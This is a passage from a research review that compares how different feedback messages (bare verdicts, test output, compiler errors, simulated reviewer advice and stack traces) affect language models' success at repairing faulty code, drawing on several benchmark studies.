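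A natural explanation for the reversal is that repairs of the same program tend to fail together, so ten attempts to fix a hopeless program are much less likely to succeed than ten fresh samples. Suppose instead that on a given problem each fresh sample is correct with probability p and each repair with probability r, all independently. The first tree then fails with probability (1−p)¹⁰(1−r)¹⁰ and its control with probability (1−p)²⁰. The second tree fails with probability (1−p)²(1−r)²⁰ and its control with probability (1−p)²². Each tree beats its control when r is greater than p, so on any one problem both trees should beat their controls or neither should. Averages over 300 problems could break this rule, but that is a less natural explanation.

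In other settings, repair beat fresh sampling by at most 8% for GPT-4 on APPS, 10% for Code Llama on HumanEval and 3% for GPT-3.5 on HumanEval, in relative terms. Comparing the methods by number of programs also slightly favors repair, because it ignores the tokens used to write explanations. The trends stayed the same when Olausson and colleagues counted all generated tokens, but repair looked somewhat worse when they simulated a user who debugs one program at a time.

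### Diagnosis as a separate bottleneck

A repair can fail because the model doesn't identify the fault, or because it identifies the fault but can't write the correction. To find out which mattered more, Olausson and colleagues recruited 15 graduate students and one professional engineer to explain the faults in 40 incorrect programs written by GPT-4, two people per program. For each program, GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from each human explanation and 25 from each of two explanations of its own. The repair prompt included the error message in both cases.

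| Problem difficulty | Repairs that passed, GPT-4's explanations | Repairs that passed, human explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 33.3% | 52.6% |

The task, the faulty program and the model writing the repair were the same in both columns, so the 19-point difference came from the better explanations. This suggests that GPT-4 had trouble working out the cause of a failure from the error message, separate from any difficulty writing code.

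Human explanations did better than GPT-4's own on 14 of the 20 problems, worse on 2 and equally well on 4, so the overall result does not depend on just one or two problems. On one problem, for which GPT-4 had written two faulty programs, none of the 100 repairs based on its own explanations worked, compared with 82 of 100 based on human explanations. But for 9 of the 40 programs, no explanation from either source led to a working repair, so diagnosis was not the only obstacle.

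Accuracy seems to be the main reason. Olausson and colleagues judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations to be obviously wrong, compared with 7 of the participants' 80. The participants were also more willing to suggest a different approach and sometimes admitted being unsure, which GPT-4 never did. Only two of their explanations contained blocks of code, so GPT-4 was rarely just copying an answer. Still, an explanation such as "use a minimum cut instead" gives part of the solution as well as a diagnosis. The participants had also read the error message and two of GPT-4's explanations before writing their own, so the comparison is between GPT-4 alone and a person helped by GPT-4.

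An experiment that paired different models had similar results. GPT-3.5's repairs on APPS succeeded 4.7% of the time with its own explanations and 11.5% with GPT-4's. On HumanEval, Code Llama's success rate rose from 9.1% with its own explanations to 39.3% with GPT-4's. All of these comparisons gave the model an explanation in every condition, so they show that a better diagnosis helps more than a worse one, but not what an explanation adds to an error message alone.

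### What has held up

The equal-budget critique has held up best, at least for small models. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) gave three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder up to eight retries on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) compared five rounds of repair with five fresh samples on HumanEval.

| Model and benchmark | Repair with execution results | Fresh samples |
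|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, MBPP+ | 68.8% | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, MBPP+ | 73.5% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, MBPP+ | 81.0% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HumanEval | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout, HumanEval | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3 32B, HumanEval | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, HumanEval | 93.3% | 90.9% |

Repair does worse than fresh sampling for the small models and as well or better for the larger ones. Verma's plausible explanation for the worse results is that a model that sees its failed program tends to write it again. Between 33% and 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% for fresh samples. This repetition does less harm when the first attempt is closer to correct. The explanation also fits İşcan's result that small models did worse after seeing their own failing code.

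The evidence for larger models is weaker. With the 70B model, repair solved four more problems out of 164 than fresh sampling did, and Arimbur's repair runs always used the most likely next token while the fresh samples were random. Arimbur also reports that repair used fewer tokens, but repair stopped at the first success, while the sampling runs seem to have drawn all five programs for every problem. In Verma's experiments, where both methods stopped early, fresh sampling used fewer tokens.

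Arimbur's claim that self-repair now works even for an 8B model also depends on the choice of control. With that model, self-repair scores 9.8 points higher than a single attempt on HumanEval, but 3.1 points lower than five samples. With Verma's 1.5B model, it scores 12.2 points higher than one attempt but 6.1 points lower than fresh samples. Chen and colleagues also measured gains over the first attempt, so those gains may not hold against fresh samples. They found that test results helped more than a bare verdict, but Verma found no significant difference between the two.

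Shinn and colleagues' claim that tests are ineffective without reflection looks wrong as a general rule, since all seven models Arimbur tested improved on their first attempts after reading plain error messages. There is more support for the claim that reflection helps. When Arimbur asked Llama 3.3 70B to reason through the error before fixing it, two rounds of repair gained 12.2 points, compared with 6.7 for the error message alone. Some of that gap may be noise, because scores on the first attempts, made before the repair prompt was used, also varied by 3 points between runs. But for the small models Verma tested, reflection never significantly beat fresh sampling and used at least 2.5 times as many output tokens.

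The main finding from the comparison with human explanations is that a model can fail to diagnose a fault it is able to repair, and this doesn't depend on the exact scores. But the 19-point gap was measured with the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on 20 mostly introductory problems, so it is a poor guide to how much a human explanation would help a current agent.

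## What changes when the same faulty code gets a different message?

Dai and colleagues built FeedbackEval, a code repair benchmark, to test how the feedback message affects a model's repair. They give the model a faulty program with one message, ask for one repair, and then give it the same program with a different message.

The study has two published versions, which need to be kept separate. The April 2025 version covers 394 Python tasks and four types of message. The February 2026 version covers 572 faulty programs and six types of message, and adds SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs from real GitHub projects. Both versions tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, GLM-4 and Qwen2.5, along with Gemini 1.5 in the first and DeepSeek-R1 in the second. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

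### Six messages compared with a bare verdict

These are the averages over the five models in the 2026 version.

| Message | Repair@1 | Difference from the bare verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed (several kinds combined) | 63.6% | +10.5 |
| Reviewer who saw the reference solution | 62.9% | +9.8 |
| Test output | 57.9% | +4.8 |
| "The code is wrong. Please fix it." | 53.1% | – |
| "Compiler" messages | 49.2% | −3.9 |
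| Reviewer without the reference solution | 48.8% | −4.3 |

Test output raised the repair rate by about 5 points, a modest gain compared with the 53% that the models repaired with no detail. The 0.4-point gap between the bottom two rows is too small to mean anything, and the 0.7-point gap between the top two probably is too.

The prompt template in the 2025 version begins with an instruction to "correct the given erroneous code", whatever message follows. Every arm therefore contains a true verdict, and "The code is wrong" adds almost nothing to it. In terms of the six-arm design, the third column estimates the effect of adding detail when the agent already knows the code has a fault.

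FeedbackEval has no condition without a message, so the value of the verdict itself remains unknown. The 53.1% includes any faults the models would have noticed anyway. The verdict is also always right, because every program in the pool is faulty.

The "compiler" row also needs a different label. Python has no separate compile step that would catch most faults, so Dai and colleagues used pylint, a tool that reads code without running it and reports likely errors and poor style. These reports can be accurate but unrelated to why a program fails its tests. The 49.2% is therefore weak evidence about real compiler errors, such as a missing colon that stops a program from running.

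### How advice can do worse than no detail

The two simulated reviewers are the most informative pair in the table because they differ mainly in whether they were given the correct program. The model scored 14.1 points higher with advice from the reviewer that had it, a difference almost three times the gain from test output. Some of that difference probably comes from the reviewer leaking the solution rather than diagnosing the fault better. But leakage can't explain why the other reviewer's advice led to worse results than no advice, even though the model could have ignored it.

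An example from the 2025 version shows how this can happen. A program failed because of one argument too many in a function that creates a signature hash. The same program drew four messages:

- The test output included a traceback that identified the argument mismatch. The model removed the extra argument and the program passed.
- Pylint reported unused arguments. The model tidied some of the code but kept the error.
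- The simulated human reviewer wrote detailed suggestions about importing keys and about hash compatibility. The model added exception handling and made the program more complicated, with the extra argument still there.
- After the bare verdict, the model made a superficial change that also failed.

The reviewer's message was the most elaborate of the four and directed the model to the wrong part of the program. The prompt made this more likely because it includes a guideline to address the improvement points in the feedback. A model that follows this guideline will use its only attempt on those points, even if they are irrelevant.

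How accurate must advice be to beat a bare verdict? Suppose correct advice leads to a repair in 62.9% of cases, the rate for the reviewer with the reference solution, and misleading advice in 35%, which is an invented figure. A reviewer who is right with probability q then produces a repair rate of

$$0.629\,q + 0.35\,(1-q)$$

This reaches the bare verdict's 53.1% only when q is about 0.65. The observed 48.8% would correspond to a reviewer who is right about half the time. The true numbers could be quite different. But whenever misleading advice hurts more than correct advice helps, as it does here (18 points against 10), advice that is right more often than not can still lower the repair rate. A reviewer who is right only half the time is also plausible for models of this period, since 40% of GPT-4's explanations of its own faults were obviously wrong in the study by Olausson and colleagues.

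### The ranking by benchmark

The 2025 version reports each model's scores separately for HumanEval, which has short self-contained functions, and CoderEval, whose functions come from real projects and often depend on other project code. The scores below are averages over the five models.

| Message (2025 version) | HumanEval | CoderEval |
|---|---|---|
| Test output | 83.5% | 38.5% |
| Bare verdict | 79.2% | 34.6% |
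| Pylint | 82.2% | 29.4% |
| Simulated human reviewer | 72.4% | 28.6% |

Compared with the bare verdict, test output scored about 4 points higher on both benchmarks, and the reviewer scored 6 or 7 points lower. Only pylint's direction varied, from 3 points above the bare verdict on HumanEval to 5 points below on CoderEval. The drop is plausible because pylint checks code mainly against the general rules of Python, while faults in CoderEval often concern how a particular project's own functions behave.

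Pylint's lead on HumanEval is less certain. Dai and colleagues ran a separate experiment over several rounds, with one faulty program for each of the same 164 problems, and pylint scored 1.3 points lower than the bare verdict in the first round.

In the 2026 version, Dai and colleagues report that the differences between messages grow as tasks become more complex, especially when the faulty code is part of a whole repository. If so, HumanEval is a poor guide to the work coding agents now do. A message could usefully rule out much more in a large project than in a ten-line function, which can be checked by reading it.

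### Three rounds instead of one

The multi-round experiment used all 164 HumanEval problems and 100 problems sampled from CoderEval. After each failed repair, the model received a new message of the same type about its latest program. The results are again averages over the five models in the 2025 version.

| Message | HumanEval, rounds 1 / 2 / 3 | CoderEval, rounds 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Test output | 83.0 / 87.8 / 89.1% | 44.5 / 48.7 / 49.3% |
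| Bare verdict | 80.3 / 83.1 / 83.2% | 39.2 / 40.7 / 41.3% |
| Pylint | 79.0 / 80.7 / 81.3% | 33.9 / 37.4 / 38.0% |
| Simulated human reviewer | 72.6 / 75.6 / 76.7% | 34.4 / 37.5 / 38.3% |

The advantage of test output over the bare verdict more than doubled on HumanEval, from 2.7 points to 5.9, and grew from 5.3 to 8.0 on CoderEval. This is probably because a second bare verdict adds only that the latest repair failed, in the same words as the first, while a second test run gives results for the new program. Experiments with one round will therefore tend to understate how much test output helps an agent that keeps attempting repairs.

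Most of the gain came in the second round, and the 2026 version also reports that progress slows after two or three rounds. Scores never fall for any model or message, as expected if programs leave the loop once they are repaired. Dai and colleagues ran each setting only once, so differences of about a point may be noise.

### The same experiment run by another team

Lalonde and colleagues repeated the 2025 version with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reusing the published faulty programs and messages. They left out the multi-round experiment because Dai and colleagues had not published which CoderEval tasks they sampled.

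The order of the messages mostly held. GPT-4o scored 60.4% with test output and 57.5% with the bare verdict, while Claude scored 66.6% and 62.5%. Both models scored lower with Pylint or the simulated reviewer than with the bare verdict. But the overall figures are simple averages of the two benchmarks, which gave conflicting results for GPT-4o.

| Message to GPT-4o | HumanEval, original | HumanEval, replication | CoderEval, original | CoderEval, replication |
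|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test output | 85.6% | 78.7% | 37.8% | 42.1% |
| Bare verdict | 81.0% | 79.3% | 35.4% | 35.7% |
| Pylint | 82.7% | 77.4% | 28.5% | 30.8% |
| Simulated human reviewer | 71.6% | 72.0% | 28.5% | 28.5% |

In the replication, the advantage of test output came entirely from CoderEval, where GPT-4o repaired about 15 more of the 230 programs with test output than with the bare verdict. On HumanEval, it repaired one fewer of the 164 programs with test output. Lalonde and colleagues report no significance test for these Python results. The net gain of 15 would be significant at the 5% level if the two messages led to different outcomes on no more than about 50 of the 230 programs, so the gain is probably real.

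The score for test output on HumanEval also fell by 6.9 points between the two studies, which is more than the gap between test output and the bare verdict in either study. The studies may have scored different faults. Dai and colleagues had built 3,736 faulty programs for the 394 tasks, and their score of 85.6% doesn't match any whole number of repairs out of HumanEval's 164 tasks. Either way, a lead of 3 or 4 points on HumanEval can disappear when someone else runs the experiment.

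### Fifty tasks in Java

In the second half of their study, Lalonde and colleagues took 50 Java tasks from CoderEval and had GPT-4o-mini make two faulty versions of each correct solution. One version had a logic error, such as a wrong condition or an off-by-one mistake. The other failed to compile, because of a syntax error in 92% of cases. GPT-4o-mini then attempted one repair after each message.

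| Planted fault | Simulated reviewer | Bare verdict | Tool output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic error | 37 of 50 (74%) | 43 of 50 (86%) | 41 of 50 (82%), from JUnit |
| Compilation error | 39 of 50 (78%) | 46 of 50 (92%) | 47 of 50 (94%), from the Java compiler |

Here the bare verdict did slightly better than test output. Lalonde and colleagues compared each pair of messages with McNemar's test, which considers only the programs that the model repaired after one message but not the other. They then raised the p-values with Holm's correction, because making three comparisons increases the chance of a false positive. The difference between test output and the bare verdict was far from significant (p = 0.50).

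With totals of 43 and 41, that p-value can only arise if exactly two programs came out differently, both in favour of the bare verdict. By the same reasoning, the other p-values show that with the reviewer's advice the model missed six logic repairs it had made after the bare verdict, and gained none. So neither the test output nor the advice led to any logic repair that the model didn't also make after "The code is wrong. Please fix it."

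Only seven logic errors went unrepaired with the bare verdict, so test output had almost no room to help. To show a significant advantage, it would have had to fix at least six of the seven without failing on any program repaired with the bare verdict. An advantage of about 6 points, as seen on the Python half of CoderEval, would amount to three programs, too few for the experiment to detect.

The faults were evidently easy. GPT-4o-mini repaired 86% of them after a bare verdict, while GPT-4o, a larger model, scored 35.7% on the Python tasks from the same benchmark. Lalonde and colleagues point out that the same model planted the faults, translated the tests, wrote the reviews and made the repairs, so it may have found its own kind of mistake easy to recognise. When they removed the description of what the function should do from the prompt, the model still repaired 40 of the 50 logic errors,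 so many of the faults must have been visible in the code alone.

In the Java study, the only significant pairwise differences were on compilation errors, where the reviewer's advice did worse than both the compiler message (adjusted p = 0.023) and the bare verdict (adjusted p = 0.031). Seven repairs that succeeded with the bare verdict failed with the advice, and none did the reverse. In the 2026 version of FeedbackEval, a simulated reviewer without the reference solution also scored below the bare verdict. The simulated human reviewer did so in the 2025 version, in that version's replication with both models, and on both kinds of Java fault. This finding is more consistent than the advantage of test output.

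### Did assertTrue hide the useful part?

Lalonde and colleagues suggest that test output may have helped less in Java because JUnit reports failures more briefly than pytest does. The way they built the tests matters at least as much. When GPT-4o-mini converted CoderEval's pass-or-fail scripts into JUnit tests, it kept each true-or-false condition and wrapped it in a call to assertTrue. For the median function, the difference between two ways of writing the same test would look like this:

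```java
assertTrue(median(1, 2, 3, 4) == 2.5);
// java.lang.AssertionError

assertEquals(2.5, median(1, 2, 3, 4), 0.001);
// java.lang.AssertionError: expected:<2.5> but was:<3.0>
```

The 0.001 is the permitted rounding error. In the first version, Java evaluates the comparison and passes only the result, "false", to JUnit, so JUnit cannot report either number.

*Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) gives a model different instructions for two kinds of failed assertion. The error message for a failed assertEquals includes the expected and actual values, while the message for a failed assertTrue includes only a class name, a line number and the word "null". Because the assertTrue message has no value to copy, the only possible instruction is to replace assertTrue with assertFalse.

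How much detail JUnit prints therefore depends on the assertion. Its assertEquals prints both values even without a custom message, and JUnit's reference also lists a form of assertTrue that accepts a message. A user complained on the project's issue tracker that, with the plain form, nobody can tell which assertion failed without looking up line numbers in the test code. A coding agent that receives the failure output but not the test file cannot look them up. By contrast, pytest prints the failing line of the test and the values in it, such as "assert 3 == 4" with a note that the 3 came from calling the function. The Python agents could therefore read the test's condition as well as its result.

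*On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) explains that, for a fixed program and test, the execution trace determines the returned value, which determines the verdict. Each step can only lose information. Replacing assertEquals with assertTrue removes the returned value from the message, leaving little more than the verdict. The stack trace doesn't make up for this loss, because it points to the assertion in the test, wherever the fault is.

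Test output tied with a bare verdict, as one would expect if it gave the agent no more information than the verdict did. But this explanation applies to only some faults. When a planted error makes the program crash, for example on a null value, the agent still receives the exception and its stack trace, because the program never returns a value for assertTrue to hide.

The compilation errors give a stronger reason for doubt. The Java compiler's messages kept their detail, including locations and symbols, but did about as well as the bare verdict, with 47 repairs to 46. In the Python replication, GPT-4o did no better on HumanEval with pytest's full output than with the bare verdict. In both cases, the bare verdict alone led to repairs for about 80% or more of the programs. If the faults were that easy to repair, the Java results would be tied whether the tests used assertTrue or assertEquals.

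So assertTrue probably made the test output less useful, but the Java results don't show that this changed the outcome. An experiment could test this by rewriting the same assertions with assertEquals and running both versions on the same programs. The faults would have to be harder to repair, since seven unrepaired programs are too few to reveal a difference.

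## Which parts of a compiler error, a failing test or a stack trace help?

An execution message can have several parts, and each narrows the search for a fault in a different way. One part is the value the program returned, which a Java assertion leaves out when it prints only "false". The examples below come from the median function.

| Part | Example | What it narrows down | What it leaves open |
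|---|---|---|---|
| Error class | IndexError | The kind of operation that failed | Why the index was out of range |
| Line number | Line 3 | Where Python stopped | Whether the fault is there or earlier |
| Call chain | Line 5 called median([]) | How the program reached that line | Calls that had already finished |
| Failing input | [1, 2, 3, 4] | Which cases go wrong, if other inputs pass | The faulty line |
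| Expected and actual values | 2.5 and 3 | How the result is wrong | The step that made it wrong |

A compiler error has only the first two parts. A failing input is most useful when shown with a passing one. If [1, 3, 5] passes and [1, 2, 3, 4] fails, the agent has a reason to suspect that the code mishandles lists of even length.

*On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* measures such clues in bits, where one bit halves the number of equally likely candidates. Identifying the faulty line among 32 equally likely ones gives 5 bits. If an agent tries one of 1,000 equally likely edits and gets only "fail", 999 remain, a gain of about 0.0014 bits. Agents don't consider all edits equally likely, so a verdict gives them more information than this. A correct line number can still save them many attempts.

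### Why the crash line may be correct

Suppose an agent stops the crash on empty lists by making the median function return None, and another function uses the result:

```python
def change(before, after):
    return median(after) - median(before)
```

Calling change([], [5]) now raises a TypeError at the subtraction, although the subtraction is correct. The stack trace has no entry for median, because a trace lists only the calls still in progress and median has already returned. The best clue is the end of the error text, "'int' and 'NoneType'", which shows that one of the two values was None.

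A fault becomes visible only if the faulty line runs and corrupts a value that then reaches the output. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* argues that a crash usually occurs when the value is first corrupted, close to the fault, while a failed assertion appears only at the end. That is plausible as a tendency, but the None above crashed a different function, and the paper doesn't measure how far crashes are from their causes. Sometimes no line is wrong. The original function crashes on line 3 for an empty list because a check is missing before that line.

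The programming language also affects how far an error appears from its cause. When a number is too large for its type, Rust's debug mode stops the program at that calculation. C, C++ and Java programs usually continue with a wrong value, which may cause a different error later or just a wrong answer. In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) found that such overflows made up about 44% of the runtime errors in model-written Rust and 4% to 6% in the other three languages.

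Failed assertions seem harder to repair than crashes. In *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, four Qwen2.5 models made up to five repairs using error messages. Assertion failures accounted for 79% of the remaining failures on BigCodeBench, 93% on LiveCodeBench and all 40 on HumanEval. In earlier BigCodeBench runs with related models, assertion failures were only about half of all errors across attempts. Part of the difference arises because a program that no longer crashes can then fail an assertion.

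### Removing a compiler error

Nogueira and colleagues collected 86,726 programs with compilation or runtime errors, which seven models had written for 1,651 programming-contest problems. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the errors by type. On a sample, its labels for compilation errors matched those of human experts 84% to 91% of the time, depending on the language. In the feedback experiment, a model whose program failed could try again up to twice.

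| Compilation error | Error remains | Error gone, tests still fail | All tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninitialized variable | 21.8% | 62.8% | 15.4% |
| Field or method that doesn't exist | 15.7% | 70.0% | 14.3% |
| Missing public class (Java) | 2.2% | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Unmet type requirement (Rust) | 18.1% | 69.0% | 13.0% |
| Ownership or lifetime error (Rust) | 33.6% | 53.5% | 12.9% |
| Missing import | 19.6% | 68.0% | 12.4% |
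| Other | 12.2% | 78.2% | 9.6% |
| Undeclared function | 13.7% | 78.4% | 7.9% |
| Incompatible types | 33.7% | 58.5% | 7.8% |
| Undeclared variable | 23.6% | 71.0% | 5.3% |

Most attempts removed the error without producing a correct program. One C++ program, for example, used the number type uint32_t without including the header that declares it. Adding the header fixes the compiler error but doesn't change the program's algorithm. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that feedback "reliably" resolves missing imports, but this is true only of the compiler error, which disappeared in 80% of cases. The program passed all its tests in 12% of cases.

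They attribute the differences between error types to the fact that adding an import takes one local edit, while repairing an undeclared variable requires working out how the rest of the program uses it. The results only partly support this. The undeclared-variable error disappeared in 76% of cases, almost as often as the missing import. But after the error was removed, only 7% of the programs passed all their tests, compared with 15% for missing imports. The models may have declared the variable but given it the wrong value. Undeclared variables may also be more common on hard problems, where the program would have failed anyway. From the easiest problems to the third of four difficulty levels, undeclared variables rose from 4.4% to 9.1% of compilation errors, while missing imports fell from 38.9% to 26.1%.

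In one study, runtime errors were followed by a correct program less than 10% of the time. The study didn't include a comparison without the error message, so it can't show how much the message contributed. The models it tested are also either small or have since been replaced by newer ones.

### The error message and the test, compared on real bugs

Parasaram, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *The Fact Selection Problem in LLM-Based Program Repair*, came closer to measuring what each part of a message contributes. For real bugs from Python projects, they gave a model the faulty function with different combinations of seven facts, including the error message with its stack trace, the failing test's code, and the GitHub bug report. The model wrote 15 repairs for each combination.

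Including the error message and stack trace in the prompt raised the success rate on 157 bugs by 48% for GPT-3.5 and 41% for Llama 3 70B. These are relative gains, averaged over the other facts a prompt could include. Including the failing test's code raised the success rate by 6% and 17%, respectively. The code may have added little because the output of a failing Python test often includes part of it.

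An average can also hide facts that matter for particular bugs. GPT-3.5 repaired nine bugs only when it had the error message and seven only when it had the test. For Llama, the numbers were eight and seven. Some of these repairs could be luck, since a model can miss a bug 15 times and then repair it by chance with a different prompt. The experiment supplied the error message and stack trace together as one fact, so the results can't separate the effects of the error class, the line number and the call chain.

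### Too much output

GPT-3.5 repaired fewer bugs when given all seven facts than when given a good selection. On the other 157 bugs in the study, it repaired 72 with every fact and 84 with the best single combination. For one bug in the pandas data library, it wrote a passing repair in 4 of 15 tries with all the facts. After Parasaram and colleagues removed most of the facts, including the error message and the test, but kept the bug report, the model succeeded in 12 of 15. They suggest that the extra text distracted it from a crucial detail in the report.

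Newer agents choose what to run, but much of the output still doesn't help them find the fault. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 164 runs in which Claude Code tried to reproduce a bug before editing any code. Only 80 (49%) produced a file path, line number or stack trace that could help locate the bug. The rest ended in problems such as a missing software package, or in uninformative output such as "All tests passed". Useful output also made little difference to which files the agent edited. For the 46 bugs where Claude Code received such output, it edited a correct file in 43 cases, compared with 44 when it could not run the project's code. It solved all 46 bugs either way, so there was little room for improvement.

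The extra text may hurt a weaker agent. On 172 bugs that it never solved, OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B edited a correct file 54% of the time without execution and 33% with it. Lin and colleagues suggest that test output crowded the model's limited context (the text it can read at once). That is plausible, but they didn't test it by shortening the output and changing nothing else.

Build logs can exceed a model's context and bury the failure, so the reference system in *CI-Repair-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for repairing failed automated builds, summarizes them first. *LogSage* (2025) warns that keeping only lines with words like "ERROR" or "FAILED" may leave the model without enough context and lead it to guess. *LogSieve* (2026) reports that automatic classifiers can identify relevant lines with 97% accuracy, but its goal is to diagnose failures rather than repair them. Few studies directly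 measure how log length affects repair.

### Detailed messages and local patches

More detail could also hurt by making a model stick to a bad first attempt. In *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?*, Zheng, Decugis and colleagues (2024) tested this on 165 contest problems from CodeContests. Two Llama 3.1 models had up to three attempts at a program and received one of four kinds of message after each failure. In the table, "1 of 3" is the share of problems solved when the model writes three programs and submits one, and "100 of 300" is the share solved when it writes 300 and submits up to 100.

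| Message after a failure | 70B, 1 of 3 | 70B, 100 of 300 | 8B, 1 of 3 | 8B, 100 of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fresh samples) | 27.3% | 53.5% | 11.9% | 28.0% |
| Pass or fail | 28.8% | 55.9% | 10.9% | 30.9% |
| Failed tests, with values and errors | 29.5% | 56.2% | 10.9% | 29.5% |
| Failed and passed tests | 29.5% | 55.0% | 10.7% | 30.4% |
| Debugger output | 26.5% | 54.8% | 9.9% | 29.1% |

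Adding the expected and actual values to a bare verdict barely helped. With three programs, it raised the 70B model's score by 0.7 points, or about one problem, and left the 8B model's score unchanged. One reason may be that contest problems, like the TransCoder tasks, usually include the expected outputs for the visible tests.

Zheng and colleagues offer a different reason. They compared successive programs and found that more detailed messages led to more similar ones, so the models were patching their old programs instead of trying new approaches. They argue that patching works for simple bugs but that hard problems require variety. This argument is a conjecture, because they didn't compare the four messages on easy and hard problems separately.

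The scores only weakly support the conjecture that detail does harm by reducing variety. If it were true, scores should fall steadily as messages become more detailed, but with 300 programs the 8B model scored higher with both failed and passed tests than with failed tests alone. The evidence from recorded variable values is also unclear. Debugger output containing them had the lowest score in every column, but in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, adding them made successive programs less similar (0.91 instead of 0.96 on BigCodeBench).

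Zheng and colleagues provide better evidence that variety helps. After they trained a 70B model further on successful attempts, its successive programs were less alike, and its score with 300 programs rose from 56.2% to 61.1%. But the training could also have improved the model in other ways. Researchers could test this directly by sending a model the same detailed message twice, once asking it to patch the program and once asking it to start over, on both easy and hard problems.

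### What a checker should return

*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) separated the parts of a message more cleanly, although its main task wasn't code. A model had to win a small text-adventure game by writing a plan of up to four commands. An external program ran the plan and reported any command that was impossible at that point. The model had up to four tries, and the prompt for each retry included the rejected plan. Ray and Goyal ran the same 50 games with each of four kinds of feedback.

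| Feedback on an invalid command | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original error message | 14 of 50 games won | 8 |
| Location and rejected command | 18 | 9 |
| Location, rejected command and valid alternatives, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same, as labelled fields in JSON | 36 | 29 |

Most of the gain came from listing up to 12 valid alternative commands. In the JSON format, Qwen won 18 more games with the list than without it, and Llama won 20 more. Switching between prose and JSON changed the number of wins by at most one.

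Adding the location gave the model almost no new information, because the original error already gave the position of the failed command ("Command 1 is not admissible") and the model could look up that command in its rejected plan. The small gain therefore doesn't show that locations are useless. The list of alternatives could also reveal things about the game, such as what was in a chest, so it may have done more than help the model correct one command.

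As with compiler errors, removing the reported error didn't always solve the task. With the original message, 35 of Qwen's 36 failed plans ended in an invalid command. When the message gave the alternatives in prose, only 2 of its 15 failed plans did, and the other 13 failed for other reasons.

Ray and Goyal also tried 15 HumanEval problems, with one visible test each. Qwen's first program passed the visible test every time, although one of the programs failed the hidden tests. Because the checker never reported a failure, the experiment provides no evidence about repairing code.

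Ray and Goyal recommend that a checker return the location of the failure, the observed and expected values and, where it can list them, the valid alternatives. For code, a compiler is in the best position to list alternatives. It could give the variables available at a given line, the fields of a type, or the header that declares uint32_t. A failing test can't list the correct programs, and the closest it can come is to give the expected output.

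## Which agents act on execution results, and which need words?

A message can contain everything an agent needs and still make no difference if the agent doesn't act on it. Reliance is how much an agent's revision changes when a researcher removes, replaces or contradicts a message. Usefulness is the change in how often the revision is correct.

Suppose an agent reads that a median function returned 3 instead of 2.5 for [1, 2, 3, 4], and it responds by rounding every result down. It changed the code because of the message, but the function is still wrong. Another agent might submit the same program whatever it reads, so even a perfect diagnosis wouldn't help it.

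Most experiments report only pass rates, which can fail to show that an agent relies on a feedback message. If removing the message changes the pass rate by more than chance would explain, the agent was acting on it. If the rate stays the same, the agent may have ignored the message, or the message may have led to as many failures as repairs.

### Nine combinations over ten rounds

Han and colleagues tested models under each of ConvCodeWorld's nine combinations of compiler, test and verbal feedback, giving them ten rounds to revise their answers to 1,140 Python problems. Partial test coverage meant running only the first three tests, and GPT-4o wrote both the novice and the expert verbal feedback. The table shows the share of problems solved within ten rounds.

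| Feedback in addition to compiler messages | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-Coder 33B | Qwen1.5-32B | CodeLlama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt, before any feedback | 46.0% | 41.6% | 32.0% | 21.8% |
| Nothing | 46.0% | 41.6% | 32.0% | 21.8% |
| Three tests | 60.3% | 45.5% | 41.1% | 22.9% |
| All tests | 70.5% | 46.1% | 45.3% | 23.0% |
| Novice | 46.0% | 41.6% | 32.0% | 21.8% |
| Novice and three tests | 61.9% | 50.4% | 44.6% | 26.2% |
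| Novice and all tests | 72.5% | 56.6% | 54.3% | 30.5% |
| Expert | 89.7% | 85.4% | 75.9% | 61.7% |
| Expert and three tests | 91.1% | 84.6% | 61.8% | 53.9% |
| Expert and all tests | 92.5% | 85.6% | 57.1% | 55.2% |

With feedback from all the tests, GPT-4's score rose 24.5 percentage points above its first attempt, while CodeLlama-7B's rose 1.2 points, or about 14 problems. Expert comments without tests added 43.7 points for GPT-4 and 39.9 for CodeLlama-7B. GPT-4 could therefore use either kind of feedback, but CodeLlama-7B improved substantially only with expert comments.

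Compiler messages alone added at most 0.4 points for any of the 17 models in the main experiment. This is little evidence about whether models act on compiler errors, because they rarely received any. For example, all of CodeLlama-7B's first programs compiled. The novice without tests could only restate the compiler's report, so scores hardly changed in that setting either.

A side experiment suggests that models do act on compiler errors when there are any. With a different prompt format, 1.8% of GPT-4o's programs passed at first, and 50.1% passed after one round of compiler messages. The format probably led GPT-4o to write programs that didn't compile, but some of them might have passed after a retry with no message.

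### What the expert's words contained

The simulated expert compared each program with the reference solution before commenting, so its comments contained information that neither the agent nor the test output had. Han and colleagues checked whether the comments leaked the solution and found that only 2.5% of GPT-4o's comments mentioned the reference solution and 0.1% included corrected code. When they gave GPT-4 the reference code, it solved 97.9% of the problems after one round, compared with 70.0% when it was given the comments.

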